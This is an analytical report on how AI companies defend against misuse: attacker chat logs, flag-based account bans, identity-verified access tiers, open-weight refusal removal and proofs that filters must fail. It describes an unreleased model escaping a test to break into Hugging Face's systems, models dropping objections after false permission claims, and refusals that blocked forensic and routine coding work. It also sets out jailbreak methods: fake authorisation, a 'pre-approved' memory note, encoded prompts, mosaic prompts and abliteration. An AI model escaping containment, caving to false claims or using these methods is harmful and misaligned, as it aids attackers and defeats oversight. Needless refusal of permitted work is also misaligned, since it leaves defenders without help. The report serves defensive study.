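Both of these accounts come from the company whose model the attackers used. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, uses evidence from the attackers' side. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep a log of prompts on the user's computer. Some hackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Talos's Nick Biasini in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

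Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time the hackers said they were allowed to do the work or owned the equipment, and the model complied. Some said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws. One hacker saved a note in the model's long-term memory saying that all targets were "pre-approved", to avoid repeating the claim in each session.

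A model sometimes dropped a sound objection after such a claim. One man wanted to send messages about "your Tubely account" to tens of millions of addresses. The model called this "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up to Tubely. He replied that they were former users, and the model then accepted the messages as accurate. The names of the address files suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but the model made up an innocent explanation for the names.

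Some refusals held, but others came too late. Models asked several would-be bug hunters for proof of permission, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In another case, an operator who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions asked for software to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model objected only after writing the basic tools.

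The hackers often asked for things that a security tester might need, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the FAR.AI test. The requests in that test were openly harmful, and people who repeated them almost never got an answer. Anthropic saw the same difference with one Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into harmless-looking pieces.

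The logs aren't enough to work out how often refusals fail, because they come from people careless enough to expose them, and Talos doesn't say how many logs it collected or what share of requests the models refused. For some operations, Talos recovered the instructions and finished tools but not the conversation. It also couldn't always tell criminals from security testers working for a real client. The logs also don't record whether the AI company noticed anything, so a user who got everything they asked for may have lost access the next day.

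### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes how the company reviews suspicious messages and decides what to do about the accounts that sent them. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful material to flag conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, refer it for closer investigation or ban the user. A ban may cover the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police.

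Anthropic also combines automated flags with human investigation, and it used both to find 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Its investigators can't have looked this closely at most of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. After an investigation, Anthropic adds what it learned to its automated detection and may share details with other companies and governments. It found one campaign of fake grassroots political posts in Kenya because of a tip from OpenAI about people who kept returning to OpenAI's service.

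### Why one flag isn't enough

Suppose that a company handles 100 million exchanges a day and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, which makes 50,000 false flags. Another 100 exchanges are malicious, and the company flags 90 of these. The share of flags that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 50,000) ≈ 0.2%.

If the company banned people after one flag, it would ban more than 500 innocent users for each malicious one. Spending five minutes reading each flagged exchange would take more than 500 full-time staff. A more sensitive classifier wouldn't help much, because even if it caught all 100 malicious exchanges, only about 0.2% of flags would be correct. False flags far outnumber correct ones because harmless exchanges are a million times as common as malicious ones.

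Counting flags by account works much better. Suppose the traffic comes from a million users who each send 100 exchanges a day, and five of them send the 100 malicious exchanges, 20 each. Each of the five gets about 18 correct flags a day, while an ordinary user gets one false flag every 20 days on average. If false flags are independent, an innocent user would get five in one day about once every 400 days across all users.

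In practice false flags aren't independent, because some people's work resembles misuse. Suppose 100 of the million users are security testers, and the company wrongly flags 5% of what they send. On an average day about 56 of them will get at least five flags. The company now has a list of 61 accounts, of which five, or 8%, are malicious. It still shouldn't ban them all automatically, but a small team could review 61 accounts in a day.

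An attacker who knows about the threshold can send the 100 malicious exchanges from 100 accounts, so that none gets more than one or two flags. The company then has to recognise that the accounts belong together. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, but he used the same program each time, which made the accounts easier to link. The program always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic also looks for shared technical details among accounts that resellers control, and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one by one.

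### Harm before the ban

Monitoring detects misuse from patterns of activity, and an attacker may do damage before a pattern emerges. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one before Anthropic banned its accounts. The test seems to have failed, but the group had also built simulation software that runs without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on the service's own computers with other AI models, so banning the consultant did not stop the surveillance.

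Anthropic has more time to catch a misuse campaign that needs a long time to reach its goal. A French advertising firm used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites had attracted much of a real audience. This is only weak evidence that the ban prevented harm, because most of the influence campaigns in the same report had little or no real audience anyway.

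These are also the cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish. Neither company gives an estimate of how many campaigns it misses.

### New accounts, stolen accounts and other companies

A banned user can return under another name, as the operator of the biology platform did, much as a spammer registers another domain. Large operations keep accounts in reserve. The Chinese company Alibaba was using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Companies can make it harder for banned users to return by checking identities.

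Stolen accounts are harder to deal with. Businesses connect their software to a model with a secret code called an API key, and anyone who finds the key can use the model at the owner's expense. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, and the campaign got into the internal systems of at least 14 of its 42 targets. When an attacker uses stolen keys, *b* in the cost formula from the first section is only what it takes to find another key, while the owner is billed for the attacker's use and comes under suspicion for it.

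Attackers also divide their work among AI companies so that no company sees all of it. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people in two weeks. Models from other companies made the pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps convincing. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play to Claude. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies, which could then look for the part of the operation that used their models.

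Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Staff at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of its safeguards. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to a competitor's leading model. One of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs ran into refusals while looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram and switched to a model without safeguards. That model did the work and, in at least one case, copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

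### Privacy and data that nobody keeps

Monitoring lets a company's staff read conversations that users may have thought were private, including many that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 biology research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, but they still need to read the surrounding conversation to judge a flag fairly.

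Many businesses won't accept this, because their prompts contain trade secrets or their customers' data. For this reason, the biology platform used a service with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI company deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems compatible with this arrangement judge each interaction individually. They can block a bad request, but they can't detect that the last 50 harmless-looking requests add up to an attack.

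In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI handled the problem differently. Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule to business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It then planned to soften the rule by letting these customers store the data themselves. OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which automatically searches for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning. Customers must provide the storage, and OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

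An automatic warning would restore some of the ability to find patterns that is lost under zero retention. It would be harder to replace the reviewer who reads the conversation and sees that the suspicious customer is a security firm doing its job. If only 8% of flagged accounts are malicious, as in the example above, the company would need another way to clear the remaining 92%, such as asking the customer to investigate.

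## Restricted access to the strongest models, and its limit in open weights

An AI company can also check who its customers are before they send any requests, and reserve its models' most dangerous abilities for people who can prove their identity and line of work. Anthropic and OpenAI began doing this in 2026 for hacking, where the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a request for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Cookies keep people signed in to websites, so a thief who copies them can often get into an account without the password. A security tester whose client wants a realistic attack needs the same program and would ask for it in the same words. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber,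 which OpenAI offers only to approved users, answered it.

### Withholding a model, or some of its answers

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) calls the programme an "urgent attempt" to use the model for defence.

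The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but said its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On that estimate, other leading models would have reached the same level through ordinary progress by about November 2026, so the organisations in Glasswing had only months to fix the flaws.

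Outsiders can't jailbreak a model that is kept from the public, so it doesn't need a filter against them, but they also can't use it for ordinary work. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with classifiers that block only some requests. A weaker model usually answers the blocked requests instead.

This makes false positives less serious. A customer whose harmless question looks suspicious gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the company can use a more sensitive classifier. Google's advice to websites about visitors with low scores followed the same reasoning. But the method works only on requests the classifier flags, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifier still reaches the stronger model.

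### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced two delays. One was to the training of Anthropic's next model, which the company had postponed by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted this.

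The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers still fell short of the standard Anthropic sets for stronger models. Johnson, like some other reporters, treats the two delays as one.

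The release pause looks more like an attempt to gain time to improve filters than a decision to abandon them. A developer that had stopped relying on filters would have no reason to delay a release for better ones. It would sell the model only to vetted customers, or accept the risk and release it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

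The passage Johnson quotes doesn't define the standard, though, so outsiders can't tell how close the classifiers are to meeting it. The pause also covers only general release, so vetted customers could still get new models. If the pause lasted a year, it would be hard to distinguish from a policy of restricted access.

Extra time can make the classifiers harder to jailbreak, but it won't help much with dual-use requests such as the one for the cookie program, where the answer depends on whether a client has given permission.

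### What applicants have to show

Anthropic handles that group of requests by checking the applicant. It launched its verification programme in April with a single level of access, and replaced this in October with the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
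| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital driving licences or employee badges. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents. Organisations also give their registered name, address and business number, and every applicant describes the security work they do.

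Red Team Access also requires professional evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

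These checks would have stopped many of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs, who told the model that they had permission. But the checks are better at confirming that an applicant is a real security tester than at confirming that a particular job is legitimate. A company's own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic can't easily check every test. It therefore also monitors for misuse, and requires most members to let it keep their data for that purpose.

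Anthropic doesn't publish how many applicants it rejects, but its rules exclude or limit several groups. People on the free plan can't apply. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier, even if they write exploits professionally. A firm can't yet build a product in which its own customers send prompts to the less restricted model. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that knock services offline, and the biology filters still apply to approved users.

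### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could show they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's June guide, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, tells applicants that the company may ask about their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. Approval isn't automatic, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the specialised model. The guide gives no waiting time.

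In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen requests for hacking help. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. The company tested both on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
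| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. The classifiers gave most of the protection in AISI's February attack, but AISI used a jailbreak, whereas OpenAI's published examples are undisguised requests.

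The results also show that Blue does little for people whose work is openly offensive. OpenAI recommends it for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, where the filters interfere more often, but this test didn't measure those tasks.

OpenAI tightened its security the same month. From 1 September it required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to sign in with a hardware key, a small device, so that a stolen password alone wouldn't be enough. It also encouraged customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen.

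Most of the new measures dealt with the danger of a model exceeding its instructions, and they do not stop customers from misusing one. In July an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by isolating its tests from the internet and building a monitor meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI also kept work on a forthcoming model, Astra, on hold until it had moved that work to more secure systems. Checking a customer's passport does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions, which may be why OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the company's next specialised model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

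### The "safety penalty"

The Hugging Face break-in also gave defenders their best-known complaint. When the company investigated, its usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work, and staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, uses the case to argue that safeguards designed for the general public slow down the people who respond to attacks, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business, but most companies couldn't.

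Other complaints come from people doing routine work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a developer asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in a product they were building. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer objected to waiting days for an exemption, handing over a passport and letting Anthropic keep the data. They finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

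OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers kept running into refusals from the previous version. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked while it refines its filters. It also says people don't need its programme for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known problems, which is hard to reconcile with techtipsy's account.

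In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations that had zero data retention. By October, Anthropic had relaxed this rule so that an organisation with a special exemption could join for internal work and still have its data deleted.

Neither company's reply helps someone who discovers the problem during a break-in. Even a two-day review is too slow then, so security teams have to apply before they need access. Bianco advises them to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

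Nobody has measured how much time defenders lose to refusals overall. Hugging Face's experience is one case, and bloggers rarely write about requests that the model answered. OpenAI's 1.5% comes from chosen requests that the company wants the public model to refuse, so it isn't a false positive rate.

### Stolen accounts

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". One reason is that an attacker can take over the account of someone who has already passed them.

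The risk of a stolen account grows with the number of people approved. If one approved account in 10,000 is stolen each month, a programme with ten organisations and 25 users in each would lose about one account every three years, while one with 1,000 organisations and 75 users in each would lose seven or eight a month. These numbers are invented, but any company that widens access to satisfy defenders faces the same trade-off.

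Verification greatly increases the penalty *b* in the cost formula for an attacker who applies under a real name. Getting another account means finding another identity or another plausible security firm, then waiting for a decision, whereas passing a text-message check costs about $0.25. An attacker who steals accounts avoids all this, so the companies have tried to make theft harder. Anthropic makes members replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in the lowest tier and require phishing-resistant sign-in. Red Team members must also run background checks on staff and use devices their organisation controls.

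OpenAI's terms for the programme give customers a financial reason to be careful. Most customers must cover claims against OpenAI if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. A bank can absorb that risk more easily than a two-person consultancy.

### Who gets left out

Large organisations also find the other requirements easier to meet, since they already have certificates, legal departments and managed laptops. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum for the programming tool Cursor, a user asks how to join Anthropic's programme and learns that Cursor offers it to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the strongest model as much as a bank does.

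When introducing Daybreak, OpenAI said that defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". It has since offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. In June it didn't let members pass their access on to customers. By August it was letting Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its hacking models into their own products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic similarly approves firms that use Claude on a client's behalf, as long as the client never prompts the model directly. A small hospital can therefore benefit without applying for access itself, though it has to buy the help from a supplier that the AI company has chosen.

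Governments can restrict access much more abruptly. The United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June. The Next Web reported that about 100 security researchers signed an open letter in response, arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. The government later let Anthropic restore access to the related model Mythos 5 for a vetted group of defenders.

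The two halves of the letter's argument are in tension. If Fable 5 was good enough for defenders to miss having it, it would probably have been useful to attackers too. The researchers could still be right if attackers had other models that were nearly as good, and open-weight models are the most likely candidates.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. It can't check who downloads the model, read the prompts or close an account, and whoever runs the model can leave out any classifier that came with it. People can also remove the refusals trained into the model.

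They can train the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. A quicker method, known as abliteration, needs no training at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described the idea in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They gave a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for one set from the average for the other. The result is a direction, *r*, that marks the difference between a request the model will refuse and one it will answer. If *r* has length 1 and *x* is the model's list of activations at some point, replacing *x* with

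*x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

removes whatever part of *x* points in that direction. After the researchers did this throughout the model, it rarely refused, and its other abilities were mostly intact. The method worked on all 13 open models they tried. Anyone can build the change into the weights and share the altered copy. Attackers often don't bother, according to Bianco, because some open-weight models refuse so little to begin with.

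### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material, so that there is less to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which software had removed documents related to biological threats. The software searched for suspicious terms from a list, and a classifier then judged the documents that contained them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

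The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had added protection only after the main training.

That is a much stronger result than any trained refusal has achieved on an open-weight model, but it doesn't put the knowledge out of reach. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so training on 300 million tokens would take one high-end AI chip roughly nine hours. Collecting that much relevant text would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, and someone with more text might get further than the researchers did.

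The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. An attacker who has the right scientific papers, or who connects the model to a search engine, can supply much of what the filter removed. The models were small, and a larger one might work out more of the missing facts on its own.

The Chinese company Moonshot has since tried filtering on a leading model. In October 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, in The Next Web, reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

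Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. Relatively few documents explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a model that hasn't read them lacks those details. But a model that can read a large program, follow how data moves through it and notice a mistake can already do much of what finding a vulnerability requires. Removing those skills would ruin the model for programmers, who are its main customers. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, though, and one test score doesn't show which hacking skills Kimi lost.

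### How much time the gap allows

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than two weeks after launching the model. By early December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. In August, Bianco judged that open models had closed most of the reasoning gap that once made closed models' refusals worth tolerating.

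Attackers still go to the trouble of using stolen keys and thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach closed models, so even a lead of a few months over open-weight models must be worth something to them. Defenders with access to a closed model can also benefit from that lead if they use the time to repair their software, but an access programme that keeps a hospital's security team waiting leaves the team less time for repairs. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, the restriction no longer stops attackers who can run it, and the vetted defenders' only remaining advantage is the repairs they have already made.

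## When a filter is a losing game, and the signs that it is time to switch

Restricting access shuts out some honest customers, and monitoring often catches misuse only after it has done damage. Before relying on either, a developer needs good evidence that repairing the filter is no longer enough. The table compares the filters from the earlier sections on the same four considerations, plus the harm that one successful attack can do.

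| Filter | Attacker's cost per success | Burden on legitimate users | How long a repair lasts | Cost of a failed attempt | Harm from one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | A tenth of a cent for a paid worker in 2010 | Everyone loses time, and about 9% fail distorted text at first | Weeks against software, no time against paid workers | None | One spam account |
| Antivirus signatures | A fee for disguising the file again | Low | Often less than a day | None, because attackers test in private | One infected computer, sometimes a way into a company |
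| Spam filters | 12.4 million messages per sale for one botnet | Low, with stricter rules for bulk senders | Until spammers change their wording | Damage to the sender's reputation | One unwanted message, occasionally a break-in |
| Defences for image classifiers | Computing time and an expert's attention | About 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures | Often until the first serious adaptive attack | None | One wrong label |
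| Trained refusals | For many hacking requests, a false claim of permission | More refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous | Until someone finds a new wording | None, unless the company acts on it | Possibly help with a weapon or a break-in |
| Anthropic's classifiers | $330 in queries, after months of expert work | About 0.05% of traffic refused, more in some scientific fields | One general attack still worked three months later | An account, if the company acts on flags | Possibly help with a weapon or a break-in |

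The costs aren't directly comparable, because a success can mean one account, one sale or a jailbreak that works on many requests. But they help explain why some filters lasted. Email providers could keep repairing their filters cheaply, and spammers who failed damaged the reputation of their domains and computers. Websites could tolerate a few bots, but they still stopped relying on CAPTCHAs because attackers lost nothing when they failed and harder puzzles slowed down customers.

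Anthropic's classifiers are more like spam filters than CAPTCHAs, because they rarely bother ordinary users and an attacker can lose an account after a failed attempt. But an attack they miss can do much more harm than a missed spam email.

### How far the CAPTCHA comparison goes

An attacker who fails to get past a model's safeguards can usually try again with little effort, as with a CAPTCHA. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), prompt injections were succeeding less often, but sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, even a filter that stopped 93% of them would fail this often.

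Attackers can also automate the work. Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 67 components, such as a role for the model to play or a way of encoding the request. They adapted most of these from papers, code and online forums. Software can combine the components into more than 100 million jailbreaks. Repairs to an AI filter can also burden honest users, as harder puzzles did. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 interrupted ordinary programming more often.

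The comparison is also weaker because a CAPTCHA tests for an ability that a paid worker has, while a refusal or classifier judges the content of the request or answer. Hiring someone else to type a request for a nerve agent recipe doesn't make the recipe less dangerous. Restricted access is open to a similar attack, though, since an attacker could pay an approved user to pass on the answers.

AI progress can only weaken CAPTCHAs, because each general advance leaves fewer puzzles that people solve better than machines, but developers can use the same advances to recognise harmful content. Anthropic's check that takes the least compute uses the activations of the model it protects. Timm and colleagues recommend checking the model's reasoning as well, because an attacker may get the model to encode or translate its answer but has less control over the reasoning that comes before it. Attackers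 benefit from better AI too, so progress doesn't guarantee that a content filter will stay ahead of them.

One dangerous answer from an AI model may also do far more harm than one spam account. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. This makes it more dangerous both to rely on a filter that sometimes fails and to remove one that still stops unskilled people. The history of CAPTCHAs is therefore a reason for developers to add other defences, but not to let models answer everything.

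### Proofs that no filter is perfect

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filtering has to fail, however well a developer does it, and give three reasons. The first is based on Rice's theorem, which extends Cohen's result about viruses to almost any other behaviour of a program. It implies that a filter can't always recognise forbidden programs that a model writes. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point out that recognising malware is very hard in practice too.

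Their second argument covers text of any kind and doesn't need unlimited memory. It has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, a disguised version is also forbidden when the reader knows how to undo the disguise.
2. The model can apply any reversible disguise that the user describes.
3. The filter doesn't know which disguises the user can undo.

For any answer that the filter permits, there is some disguise that would turn a forbidden answer into that exact text, so the user might decode it into something harmful. Only a filter that blocks every answer is guaranteed to block all the forbidden ones.

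In the paper's example, the user sends "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo" with instructions to move each letter back three places, which gives "all animals are equal". The instructions also tell the model to encode its answer, so a filter that checks only the answer receives gibberish.

The second premise was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in this kind of step-by-step work, though Glukhov and colleagues noted that a model with a tool for running code could do it reliably. The third premise is the one a developer can attack. Anthropic's newer classifier reads the prompt together with the answer, so it can detect the request for a code. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a prompt can contain a program, and that no filter can work out in every case what a program will do. A company can still block any instructions or answers its filter can't interpret. That would shut out some honest users,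 such as people writing encryption software, which is an ordinary trade-off between safety and false positives. At the extreme, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, a model may give only answers from an approved list, which would make it secure but nearly useless.

The third argument is the hardest to answer. Glukhov and colleagues describe a "mosaic prompt," in which an attacker asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them elsewhere. Ransomware, for example, needs a function that encrypts files, as does plenty of ordinary software. No filter can detect harm in a piece that is harmless on its own. The attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, although the model may explain that too. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign divided their work similarly. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat misuse as a security problem and use access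 controls and user monitoring.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result using cryptography. It assumes that a filter has to run much faster than the model it protects, since otherwise the company could use the filter as its model. It also assumes that the filter's designers can send prompts to the model and see its answers but can't look inside it.

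Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to open. One kind starts with a number *x* and asks for

*x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*,

the remainder when *x*, squared *t* times in a row, is divided by *N*. Here *N* is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

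An attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time recovers the instruction and follows it. A filter with less computing time can't tell the prompt from a harmless one because it can't solve the puzzle in time.

The theorem proves that a model with this weakness can exist, but not that Claude or GPT has it. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, a seemingly theoretical flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network let an attacker steal more than $60 million.

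A company that filters its own model can also avoid the second assumption. Anthropic's probe uses the model's internal activations, and the theorem doesn't cover filters with that access. Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their theorem about filters that read answers holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it relies on a model and a standard of harm that they constructed for it.

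Even if every assumption held, these proofs, like Cohen's, would not show whether finding a successful attack costs $58 or $58 million. In May 2026, the computer scientist Apostol Vassilev published a related proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. His practical conclusion is quite different from that of Glukhov and colleagues. In an announcement by NIST, the US standards institute where he works, Vassilev wants developers to keep looking for jailbreaks and repairing the guardrails until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and to prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

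One group of researchers uses an impossibility proof to recommend other defences, and another researcher uses one to recommend constant repair. The proofs can't settle which recommendation is better, because that depends on how much money and effort each approach takes.

### When the purpose isn't in the request

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a filter can fail even if nobody ever jailbreaks it. Their argument has four premises:

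1. Whether an answer contributes to misuse usually depends on who wants it and what they will do with it.
2. The model doesn't know this, and an attacker can keep it from finding out.
3. The model must therefore treat everyone who sends the same request alike.
4. Refusing all of them would stop too much legitimate work.

"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Its chief example is phishing. An email with an urgent deadline and a link to click is an ordinary email. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model never sees that page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Scanners that check messages and links when they arrive can better stop the attack.

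The argument depends most on the fourth premise, as a correction to the essay shows. Narayanan and Kapoor had made an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally made another for intimate images of people who haven't consented, but withdrew it because a model can't determine whether someone has consented. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudity and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write emails would not be. The model lacks the same kind of information in both cases, but a blanket refusal to write emails would prevent more legitimate use. A developer can estimate that loss separately for each kind of request.

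Cullen (2024) makes a similar objection in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it doesn't help to rule out either in advance.

The FAR.AI tests provide some evidence for Cullen's view. Timm and colleagues wanted requests whose harm doesn't depend on a stated purpose, so they avoided questions such as how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, which becomes an ordinary question if the attacker leaves out the crowd. Two experts rated each of 180 technical requests, partly on whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing what it asked for, and the researchers revised requests that rated poorly. For biology, nuclear and radiological weapons, and hacking, the experts mostly agreed that the requests were clearly meant for misuse. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where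 weapons work overlaps more with industry and teaching.

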